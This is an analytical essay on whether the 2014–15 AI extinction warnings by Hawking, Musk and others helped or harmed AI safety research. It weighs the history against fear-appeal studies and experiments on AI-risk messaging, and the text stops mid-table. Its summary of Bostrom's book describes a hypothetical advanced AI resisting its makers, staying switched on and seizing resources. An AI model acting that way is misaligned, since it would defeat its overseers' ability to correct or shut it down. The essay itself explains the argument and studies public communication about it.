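# Did the dramatic AI warnings of 2014 and 2015 help or harm AI safety's credibility and funding?

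## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and how their effect can be judged

Between May 2014 and January 2015, several famous people told the public that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day endanger the human race. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave the starkest warnings. AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, which here mainly means catastrophic harm. Only a handful of people did such research at the time, and most AI scientists paid them little attention. People disagree about whether the warnings helped or hurt the field. One view is that Hawking and Musk drew attention to a neglected problem, and money followed. Another is that they made the problem sound like a film plot, and scientists whose help the field needed lost respect for it.

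An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. A dramatic warning here means a public statement that uses vivid or apocalyptic language to present AI as a possible end of humanity. AI researchers, the public and funders may each take AI safety more or less seriously, so the subject can gain credibility with one audience while losing it with another.

### From May 2014 to January 2015

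The series began on 1 May 2014 with an article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published while a Hollywood film about AI was in cinemas. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would just tell it to call when it got here, yet this was more or less how the world was treating AI.

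In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which became a bestseller and, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the book of reference on its topic. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Will the machines take over?*

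Musk made his best-known remark on 24 October at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. Musk replied that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and asked for some regulatory oversight. He then compared AI research to summoning a demon, describing a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control it (transcript in The Daily Dot, *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*). Hawking's most quoted sentence was also an answer to a question, about the new software that helped him speak. He told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, 2 December).

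From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that Tegmark and others had founded the previous May, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records that the organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a speaker's statements without permission. An open letter on robust AI research followed on 11 January. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories were over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Musk gave 10 million dollars for such research four days after the letter.

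Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined in on 28 January, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned", that he agreed with Musk, and that the worry would come a few decades after machines were doing many of our jobs. This was hardly a dramatic warning, but Quartz ran the headline *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*.

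### The book and the letter

Much of the dispute is about whether the alarm, the book or the letter caused the effects on AI safety's credibility and funding, so the contents of the book and the letter matter.

Bostrom began a general book on existential risk in 2009, but the material on AI outgrew its chapter, according to his colleague Anders Sandberg in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Bostrom's argument is roughly as follows. Machines may come to surpass human intelligence, possibly quite suddenly, because a machine that designs better machines can improve itself repeatedly (an "intelligence explosion"). High intelligence does not guarantee good goals, since a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, including a trivial one such as making paperclips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. Certain intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring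 resources, are useful whatever the aim. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and it implies that a system with a harmless-looking goal may still resist its makers and take what they need to live. People should therefore work out how to control such a system before they build one.

Bostrom illustrates the conclusion with a fable, which Ough (2025) retells in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom's institute. Some sparrows set out to find an owl's egg so that the grown owl can help them build nests. They ignore the one sparrow who wants to learn how to tame owls first.

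The book is scholarly, and most of it is drier than that. Much of it concerns possible remedies, such as goals with a limited scope or ways of specifying human values indirectly. But it also supplied some of the imagery of the alarm. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press, quotes Bostrom's comparison of humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb".

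The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and has no such lines. Its signatories recommend expanded research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They never mention extinction. The difference in tone shows in how the letter and the Independent article of May 2014 continue a passage they share almost word for word. Both say that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that nobody can predict what people might achieve with AI to magnify it. Hawking and his co-authors then wrote that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter's signatories wrote that it is important to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

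*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a document attached to the letter, gave the detail. It starts with near-term matters, including jobs, liability for self-driving cars, privacy, and four technical problems. These are whether engineers built the system right (verification), whether they built the right system (validity), whether outsiders can tamper with it (security), and whether people can still correct it once it runs (control). The same four problems return in a long-term part about systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The document argues that a non-negligible chance of such systems is enough to justify a modest investment in this research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It cites Bostrom's book several times. It also quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of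 Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, which in 2008–09 had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still favoured more research on keeping complex systems predictable. Sceptics could sign the letter without embarrassment, and many did. It had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time the AAAI's own magazine printed the document in 2015.

### The field before 2014

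Until then, the research that the signatories wanted to expand had been done mostly at two small institutes. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, according to Sandberg, and for a time its main subject was the ethics of human enhancement. It hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The other institute was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), earlier called the Singularity Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, worked outside universities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the origins of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

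Mainstream AI researchers had little to do with either place. Sandberg remembers practitioners who doubted that there was "any real science to AI safety", and writes that people once sneered at several of FHI's topics. In *2015*, FLI's review of that year, Conn (2015) writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference. FLI organised the conference and so had a reason to understate earlier interest, but Sandberg's memories are consistent with Conn's account.

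There was a little contact before the warnings. Besides the AAAI panel, there was a conference in Oxford in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then brand new, gave a talk and Bostrom's early manuscript circulated. Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford meeting in September 2013. A third institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had started in Cambridge in 2012. AI safety was therefore already making slow progress before Hawking's and Musk's warnings made headlines.

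### Four claims instead of one

"Did the warnings help or harm?" bundles together at least four claims. Each needs its own evidence, and the answers need not agree.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings raised AI safety's standing with AI researchers | Researchers with no earlier tie to the subject take it up, and name the warnings as a reason | Researchers dismiss the subject as science fiction because of the warnings, or avoid it to protect their reputation |
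| The warnings raised its standing with the public | More people think the risk deserves attention and research, and the change outlasts the headlines | Opinion does not move, or people come to see the subject as a joke about killer robots or as a doom that nobody can avert |
| The warnings brought AI safety money | New donors appear and cite the warnings; spending rises faster than it did before May 2014 | Donors give other reasons, had already decided to give, or held back because of the alarm |
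| The side effects were good | Governments or companies take precautions that safety researchers want | Talk of all-powerful machines draws money and talent into building them, or fear of regulation turns AI researchers against safety work |

Signatures on the open letter are a poor measure of what AI researchers thought of the warnings, because the letter left out the warnings' dramatic language. Yann LeCun of Facebook, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research all signed it, and all criticised the alarm. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* quotes Horvitz, one of the first signatories, saying in the week of Gates's remarks that he did not expect people to lose control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." If anything, the signatures are evidence for the sober approach. They could count in favour of the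 warnings only if researchers signed because Hawking and Musk had made the subject hard to ignore.

The effect on the public is hard to judge because it could take several forms. More people may have heard of the risk, even if only from a Terminator joke, more may tell pollsters they are worried, or more may rank AI high among the issues of the day. Survey researchers call only the last of these salience, and it can stay flat while the other two rise.

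Musk is a difficult case for the claim that the warnings raised money, because he gave both the most famous warning and the most famous gift. He presumably gave because he believed AI was dangerous, and he would have believed that even if he had never mentioned demons at MIT. His gift therefore supports the claim only to the extent that public statements, his own or Hawking's, helped bring it about, for instance by drawing him into FLI's circle or by giving the institute a reputation that made him willing to fund it. The same test applies to any donor who was worried about AI before the headlines.

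The side effects are hard to judge because people disagree about which of them are good. Musk asked for regulation, while Gates said in an interview a few days before his Reddit session that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down" (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). Someone who thinks AI development should go more slowly will count early talk of regulation as a gain, but an AI researcher who fears for a grant may count it as a loss. That researcher may also think less of AI safety afterwards, which would affect the first claim too.

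People can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the warnings helped. If the warnings attracted donors but put off computer scientists, the answer depends on which group the field needed more.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

The word "because" is the hardest part of the table to justify. To say that the warnings helped or harmed is to compare what happened with what would have happened had Hawking and Musk not made them, which nobody can observe. There was only one episode, and it reached newspaper readers, AI researchers and funders all over the world at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

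AI was also changing fast. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was producing results in the early 2010s that surprised even specialists. Google had bought DeepMind for a reported 400 million dollars. The letter's signatories gave progress in AI as their reason for writing. Researchers might well have begun to take safety more seriously without any celebrity warnings, because AI had started to work. The same progress probably helped to cause the warnings, and Ough connects FHI's own turn towards AI with it. This makes the effect of the warnings harder to judge, because when one development increases both alarm and interest in safety, the two will rise together even if neither affects the other.

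Then there is the overlap between the alarm, the book and the letter, which came within nine months of each other and from largely the same circle:

- Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre when they wrote the May article, as the Faculty of Philosophy, University of Cambridge (2014) announced at the time. The article named that centre, FHI, MIRI and FLI as the places where serious research was going on, so it was in part the field's own publicity.
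- Russell and Tegmark then drafted the research priorities behind the letter, together with Daniel Dewey of FHI.
- Musk shared a session with Bostrom in Puerto Rico, on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. He and Hawking both signed the letter.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the public warnings influenced each other. The Fiscal Times' *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines* (2015) traces Gates's concern to Musk, and Musk's to Bostrom, which would make the book the source of the alarm. Yet Musk had already brought up *The Terminator* on CNBC in June 2014, a month before the book appeared, and his tweet in August brought the book to a far larger audience than an Oxford philosopher usually reaches. Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially "after the success of *Superintelligence*". Even weekly sales figures, which we don't have, would not show how much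 Musk contributed to that success, because the book's reviews and his tweets appeared in the same weeks.

Journalists also presented the sober letter and the dramatic warning as one news story. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* led with the two celebrities, mentioned the dozens of other signatories in its second paragraph, and recalled Hawking's warning about the end of humanity in its third. Looking back eight years later, Nerlich begins the account of 2015 with an open letter against autonomous weapons, although it came out that summer, and does not mention the January letter.

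The assessment also depends on which counterfactual is used. One is that Hawking and Musk say nothing, while the book and the conference go ahead unchanged. Comparing events with this case tests whether celebrity alarm was worth having. Another is that they speak up just as often but use the letter's kind of language, which tests whether alarming words had any effect beyond that of the speakers' fame. Critics of "summoning the demon" usually have this second case in mind, while defenders who reply that nobody would have listened without Musk are addressing the first.

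Three kinds of partial evidence can help in judging the warnings' effect. The first is timing. The warnings cannot have caused the AAAI panel, FHI's first safety hires or Russell's keynote, which all came earlier. The second is people's stated reasons, though these can be biased. Scholars looking back tend to credit scholarly events, as when *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark, and Sandberg admits that his history of FHI "will not be unbiased". Reasons that a donor wrote down at the time are better evidence than an organisation's later account of its own success. The third is indirect evidence from psychology experiments. For decades, psychologists have shown some people a frightening message and others a calmer one, mostly about smoking, driving and disease.

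## What research on frightening messages predicts

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat and what will happen if nobody acts. Most fear appeals also offer a remedy. An anti-smoking message, for example, might warn that smoking can kill you and name a clinic that can help you stop. Hawking and Musk emphasized the threat but offered little remedy beyond Musk's brief request for regulatory oversight and the list of institutes in the Independent article. The most relevant psychological research is therefore about people who hear of a grave danger and have little idea what to do about it.

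### Witte's model

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential account of how people react to frightening messages. It builds on an older distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte went through the steps for creating messages about technological risks as well as disease.

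People who receive a frightening message first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the danger seems trivial or remote, they stop there and do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps from the ground into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American authorities advised some 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but hardly anyone responded, because people assumed that their house was better than average and that radon was not very serious.

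If the threat seems real, people then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). When the message doesn't mention a remedy, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs.

The person then weighs efficacy against threat, deliberately or not. As long as efficacy outweighs threat, people act on the danger by accepting the message and changing their plans or behaviour. When threat begins to outweigh efficacy, at what Witte calls the critical point, they start to manage their fear instead. They may refuse to think about the subject, deny or play down the danger, or decide that the messenger is trying to manipulate them. Threat thus determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines whether they address the danger or their fear. Someone with moderate confidence in the remedy will go along with a message as the threat rises,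 until the threat looks insurmountable, and will then give up.

Witte thought that new technologies were especially likely to push people past this point. Laypeople tend to see nuclear accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology as both dreadful and poorly understood, so they perceive a serious threat and don't know what to do about it. Anyone who believed Hawking in 2014 would presumably have seen AI the same way. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments reassured their citizens that reactors at home were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened and 43% asked about prevention and the effects of radioactivity. Witte concluded that risk messages need to cover remedies as well as the size of the danger.

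### What the pooled experiments found

Several meta-analyses have pooled experiments on these ideas. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals persuade better than weak ones but can also provoke defensive reactions. Messages that combined strong fear with a convincing remedy changed behaviour most.

The largest of these reviews, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), collected 127 articles with 248 separate samples and about 27,000 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The review measured how much closer the first group came to the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour. It reported this as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the spread of scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small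 and 0.5 is medium.

The average effect was 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had a larger effect (0.43) than messages without one (0.21). The 0.21 figure is more relevant to Musk's remark, and it is still positive. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear appeals make things worse on average and found none.

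They also compared high fear with moderate fear, using 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear. The difference was practically zero (−0.05). This bears on the 2014 counterfactual in which Hawking and Musk speak just as often but use calmer language, and it suggests that their apocalyptic wording neither helped nor hurt. However, the margin of error ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest effect in either direction would fit the data. The "moderate" messages in these experiments were also still frightening, and the open letter, which mentioned only "potential pitfalls", was probably milder than that.

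Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured people's behaviour rather than their intentions, which left six studies. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and greater efficacy helped only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and his colleagues advised against using threatening messages unless a pilot study had shown that the campaign raised people's efficacy.

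Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, then examined whether it matters more to tell people that a remedy works or that they can carry it out. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counting effects on intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. The overall effect was 0.31, much the same as before. Fear appeals that said the remedy worked had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference, but this result is shaky because only one of the 84 papers had varied that information separately.

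Bigsby and Albarracín's review also gives the best indication of how much a remedy helps. In 19 comparisons, everyone received a frightening message, but only some also received a convincing remedy. Adding the remedy had an effect of 0.79, more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals themselves. On this evidence, the way to improve Musk's remark was to keep the demon comparison and add two sentences about what researchers could do.

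Musk's demon comparison may even have undercut the remedy, since the man in it wrongly believes he can control the demon. The theory predicts that a frightening message will backfire if it tells people that the recommended precaution does not work well. A few experimenters have tried such messages. Across the 17 comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín found, the average effect was still positive, at 0.23, and they could not distinguish it from the effect of saying nothing about how well the precaution works.

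### Why the reviews disagree

The dispute over whether fear appeals work has lasted for decades. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of experiments.

Peters and colleagues required each study to vary both threat and efficacy because messages with and without a remedy usually differ in other ways. If the messages with remedies are mostly about vaccination and the ones without are mostly about drunk driving, comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of remedies. Their rule avoids this problem but leaves only six studies, so one odd result can change the answer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but many of their comparisons ran across different experiments, and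 their outcome measure combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions. In their data, messages that stressed only how severe a danger was improved attitudes and intentions, while the effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A subtler reason is that people may believe they can act effectively even when a message doesn't tell them so. They already know they can floss, for example. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked even without an efficacy statement, but many of the participants may already have held this belief, as Witte's model allows. Peters and colleagues were interested in people who lack it.

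Individual experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data show that a frightening message's effect can vary widely with efficacy. In one experiment on bulimia, the effect was −0.60 when efficacy was low and 1.40 when it was high. But each comparison had only 22 people, and the same data include a study in which the message without any efficacy statement did best, at 1.42. Small experiments can therefore be cited to argue either that fear backfires or that it never does.

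By 2018, as the leading critics of fear appeals saw it, they and their opponents agreed that threatening messages have at best small effects on people with little efficacy (belief that they can reduce the threat), unless something else raises it. They still disagreed about whether the effect on such people is weak, absent or negative. Together, the reviews make a large average backlash against the AI warnings unlikely, but they also give little reason to expect much action from people who knew of no remedy, which in 2014 meant nearly everyone. Newspaper readers also had no past experience of making AI safe that might have raised their efficacy.

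### Dangers that are shared and distant

Smokers who are warned that smoking could kill them can protect themselves by quitting. Hawking, by contrast, described a danger that threatened everybody, lay at an unknown distance in the future, and that no reader could avert alone.

The reviews include some experiments on collective dangers, and the results are weaker or at least less certain. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, close to the overall average, but from only 13 samples and with a margin of error that almost reached zero. Bigsby and Albarracín, who did not count attitudes, found just 0.06 for the environment. Perhaps frightening messages about shared dangers change what people think more than what they do, though the two reviews also differ in which experiments they included. In a small 1965 experiment by Powell, which is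 among Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, a threat to the listener's family had a large positive effect (0.84) and a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01). Each comparison had fewer than 30 people, so this result is only suggestive.

COVID-19 was also a shared danger, though a more immediate one. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment with about 370 people, some of whom read a more threatening article than others. The more threatening article raised readers' sense of threat slightly but did not change their intention to follow COVID rules. Most participants must already have heard a good deal about the virus, so an article would have had little to add. Readers in 2014 had heard much less about the dangers of AI, except from films.

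Climate change is a closer match, and one study of climate messages supports critics of alarm about AI. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of Berkeley argued that dire messages about global warming threaten many people's cherished belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that strikes innocent people does not fit this belief, and one way to protect the belief is to doubt the catastrophe.

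In Feinberg and Willer's first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about how just they thought the world was, then read a news article on global warming. For half of them the article ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). Students who read the hopeful ending were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science (Association for Psychological Science, *global warming warnings can backfire*). In the second experiment, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences before answering questions about climate change (Scientific American, *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*). Some got sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to strengthen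 their belief in a just world, while others got sentences saying the opposite, meant to weaken it. Feinberg and Willer found support for their explanation in both experiments.

The mechanism is plausible for AI. It differs from Witte's in that people reject the message because it contradicts their view of the world, and not just because they feel helpless. But 97 students and 45 internet users are a weak basis for a rule about public communication. In the first experiment, the article with the less frightening ending was also the one that offered a remedy, so the students may have responded to the remedy, as Witte would expect, and not to the ending.

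Thirteen years later, a much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested eleven kinds of message on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One kind was meant to alarm people. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, a later study with a similar set of messages, describes this kind as emotionally intense information designed to induce negative emotions. The control group in that later study read a neutral passage from *Great Expectations*.

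The effects were mostly small and depended on what the team measured. Presenting climate change as close and personal raised belief the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. The alarming message raised people's willingness to share information about climate change the most, by about 12%. None of the eleven interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and some made them do less. *Integrating Digital Health, Citizen Engagement, and Behavioral Science for Climate Change Mitigation* also stresses this result.

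This fits the warnings of 2014 rather well. An alarming message about a remote, collective danger may spread further than a calm one while persuading its readers only a little and getting almost none of them to do anything that takes effort. Spreading further can still help a neglected subject, because the message can reach the few people in a position to act. The experiment cannot show whether this happened for AI safety, since an average over 59,000 ordinary people does not measure how a handful of donors and professors responded.

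### When the predicted danger does not arrive

People may also lose trust in whoever gave a warning if the danger fails to appear. The experiments on fear appeals are too short to settle this. In nearly four in five of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, people gave their answers on the day they saw the message, and they answered more than two weeks later in only 27. It is reasonable to guess that people come to discount a forecaster who has been wrong several times, but these data cannot show whether they do or how fast.

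Even if the guess is right, it is hard to apply to Hawking. A storm warning soon expires, and everyone can see whether the storm came. Hawking gave no date, so the BBC's readers could not point to a day when he was proved wrong, and Gates put the worry decades away. This protects the speaker in the short run, but people who hear the same undated warning for years may begin to count each uneventful year against it. Any loss of trust would have come long after January 2015. It would probably also have been smaller for the document attached to the open letter. That document spoke of a "non-negligible" chance and compared safety research with fire insurance, which people don't consider a mistake just because there was no fire.

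### From smoking to the standing of a research field

Witte's model has to be stretched to apply to the AI warnings. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled were about health. Those experiments counted a message as successful if people did things like put on sunscreen or book a test. They didn't measure whether the message improved people's opinion of the field behind it, such as dermatology.

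The nearest thing to credibility in this research is message derogation, which means dismissing a message as exaggerated or manipulative. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021), which tested the model on social distancing during the pandemic, included it. The model's variables accounted for 64% of the differences in people's behaviour but only 20% of the differences in derogation. Low efficacy went with more defensive reactions, but fear was unrelated to them or went with fewer, so people who scoff at a warning have not necessarily been frightened by it. The model's account of constructive action held up, but its account of defensive reactions, which critics of Musk need, did less well.

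The speaker matters as well, though the reviews have little evidence on this. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test the effect of the source across all their studies because too few experimenters had described it. Three experiments in their data varied the speaker's credibility. In Fukada's from 1975, a credible source raised the effect from −0.19 to 0.58 when efficacy was low, and from 0.31 to 0.89 when it was high. Another, from 2012, found a weaker effect in the same direction, and one from 2008 found the opposite. If Fukada was right, the same warning from Hawking could persuade a newspaper reader, who thinks of him as a genius, and annoy an AI researcher, who knows his expertise was in physics.

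The participants also don't resemble AI researchers. More than half of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples were made up of university students. Bigsby and Albarracín mention one experiment, by Nabi and colleagues (2008), that separated people who felt they knew a lot about the topic from those who did not. Men who felt well informed responded better to a message about the remedy alone than to one with a strong or weak fear appeal. Women did not show this difference. This is one study on a health topic, but a field full of confident, well-informed men might have been a poor audience for Musk's warning about "summoning the demon".

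Witte's categories fit collective dangers badly. Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of managing fear, like denial. But these people cannot make the reactor safe on their own, and protesting may be the most practical thing they can do about it. Similarly, someone who wrote to a politician after hearing Musk could have been managing fear or acting on the danger, and the model gives no clear way to tell which.

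### A prediction for three audiences

Despite these reservations, the model can help compare two messages. Suppose a member of the public, an AI researcher and a wealthy donor with no earlier interest in the subject each hear Musk's remark at MIT, and separately read the open letter with its list of research priorities. The table scores how each person would see the four ingredients in each message, from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The scores are rough guesses.

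A danger counts as a threat only if it is both severe and likely, so the threat score is the lower of those two scores. Likewise, the efficacy score is the lower of the other two. If threat is 0 or 1, people don't respond. If it is 2 or more, they act when efficacy is at least as high as threat and turn defensive when it is lower.

| Audience and message | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Threat / efficacy | Prediction |
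|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Musk's remark | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 / 0 | Defence: jokes, denial, fatalism |
| Public, open letter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 / 0 | No response |
| AI researcher, Musk's remark | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 / 1 | No response |
| AI researcher, open letter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 / 2 | Action: signing, perhaps new research |
| Donor, Musk's remark | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 / 1 | Defence: dismissing the subject |
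| Donor, open letter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 / 2 | No response |

The public scores lowest on self-efficacy because the proposed remedies, regulation and research, were things for other people to do. The researcher gives Musk's warning a 0 for susceptibility because someone who trains programs to recognise images does not expect to face the "demon" he described. The letter does better with this reader because it starts from familiar problems, such as software that outsiders can tamper with, and proposes work that a computer scientist knows how to do. The donor can give money, but Musk did not say to whom. The letter described what the money could fund, but in language so mild that a donor with many other appeals to consider might not have felt any urgency.

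Several of these predictions would change if a single rating moved by one point. If the newspaper reader thinks dangerous AI is centuries away, susceptibility drops to 1 and the predicted response changes from defensiveness to indifference. If the donor already knows of an institute working on the problem, response efficacy rises to 2 and Musk's remark alone should be enough to prompt a gift.

For the donor, the two messages also work better together than apart. Combining the threat scores from Musk's warnings with the remedy scores from the letter gives 3, 2, 2 and 3, which predicts action, although neither message alone did. If that is right, neither would have brought in a donor's money without the other, so it is a mistake to ask which one did. Bostrom's book, with its hundreds of pages on both the danger and possible remedies, might have had the same effect on anyone who read it all.

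The model's prediction for AI researchers who hear Musk looks wrong, or at least incomplete. Researchers who see no danger from AI should ignore his remark, yet LeCun, Etzioni and Horvitz criticised the alarm. This fits the model if they had a different threat in mind. Talk of demons and regulators could endanger the field's reputation and its grants, and researchers might well consider this danger both serious and likely. They can also respond easily, by telling a journalist that Musk is wrong. With threat and efficacy both high, the model predicts such a rebuttal as a sensible precaution rather than a defence against fear.

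## Experiments with messages about AI catastrophe

No experiment from 2014 seems to have tested Hawking's or Musk's own words. Most experiments on messages about AI catastrophe date from 2024 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI a daily news subject. They are more relevant here than experiments on smoking or climate change, but their participants had already heard a great deal about AI.

### The distraction argument

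Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, for example through biased decisions or disinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a version of this complaint from 2016, soon after the warnings, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in Nature about a "blind spot" in AI research. In 2023 Nature's editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial. Researchers who work on bias or privacy and accept this argument will probably see AI safety as a rival, so the argument can damage the field's credibility whether or not it is sound.

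Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate the public debate on AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
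- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it must deny a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues find the first premise weak. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT could more simply explain both the investment and the alarm. They add that extra investment might also pay for work on present harms. Many academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction as the executives did. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in seeing the argument fail.

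The claim about hype is still popular. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's power. The claim about politicians has at least one counterexample. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks.

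None of the four effects concerns what ordinary readers worry about, but the argument often also rests on an unstated premise that people have a limited capacity for worry and that headlines about extinction use it up. Hoes and Gilardi tested this premise.

### Doomsday headlines and present worries

Three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in all, and nobody took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 from the United States.

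Each participant saw five headlines with their opening lines, or none. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's about immediate harms and a third's about the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in writing quality. In the first experiment, participants then rated only whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. In the third, they asked all three questions.

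The table shows how people's average ratings changed after they read the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
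| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (scale 1–5) | not asked | +0.25* (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
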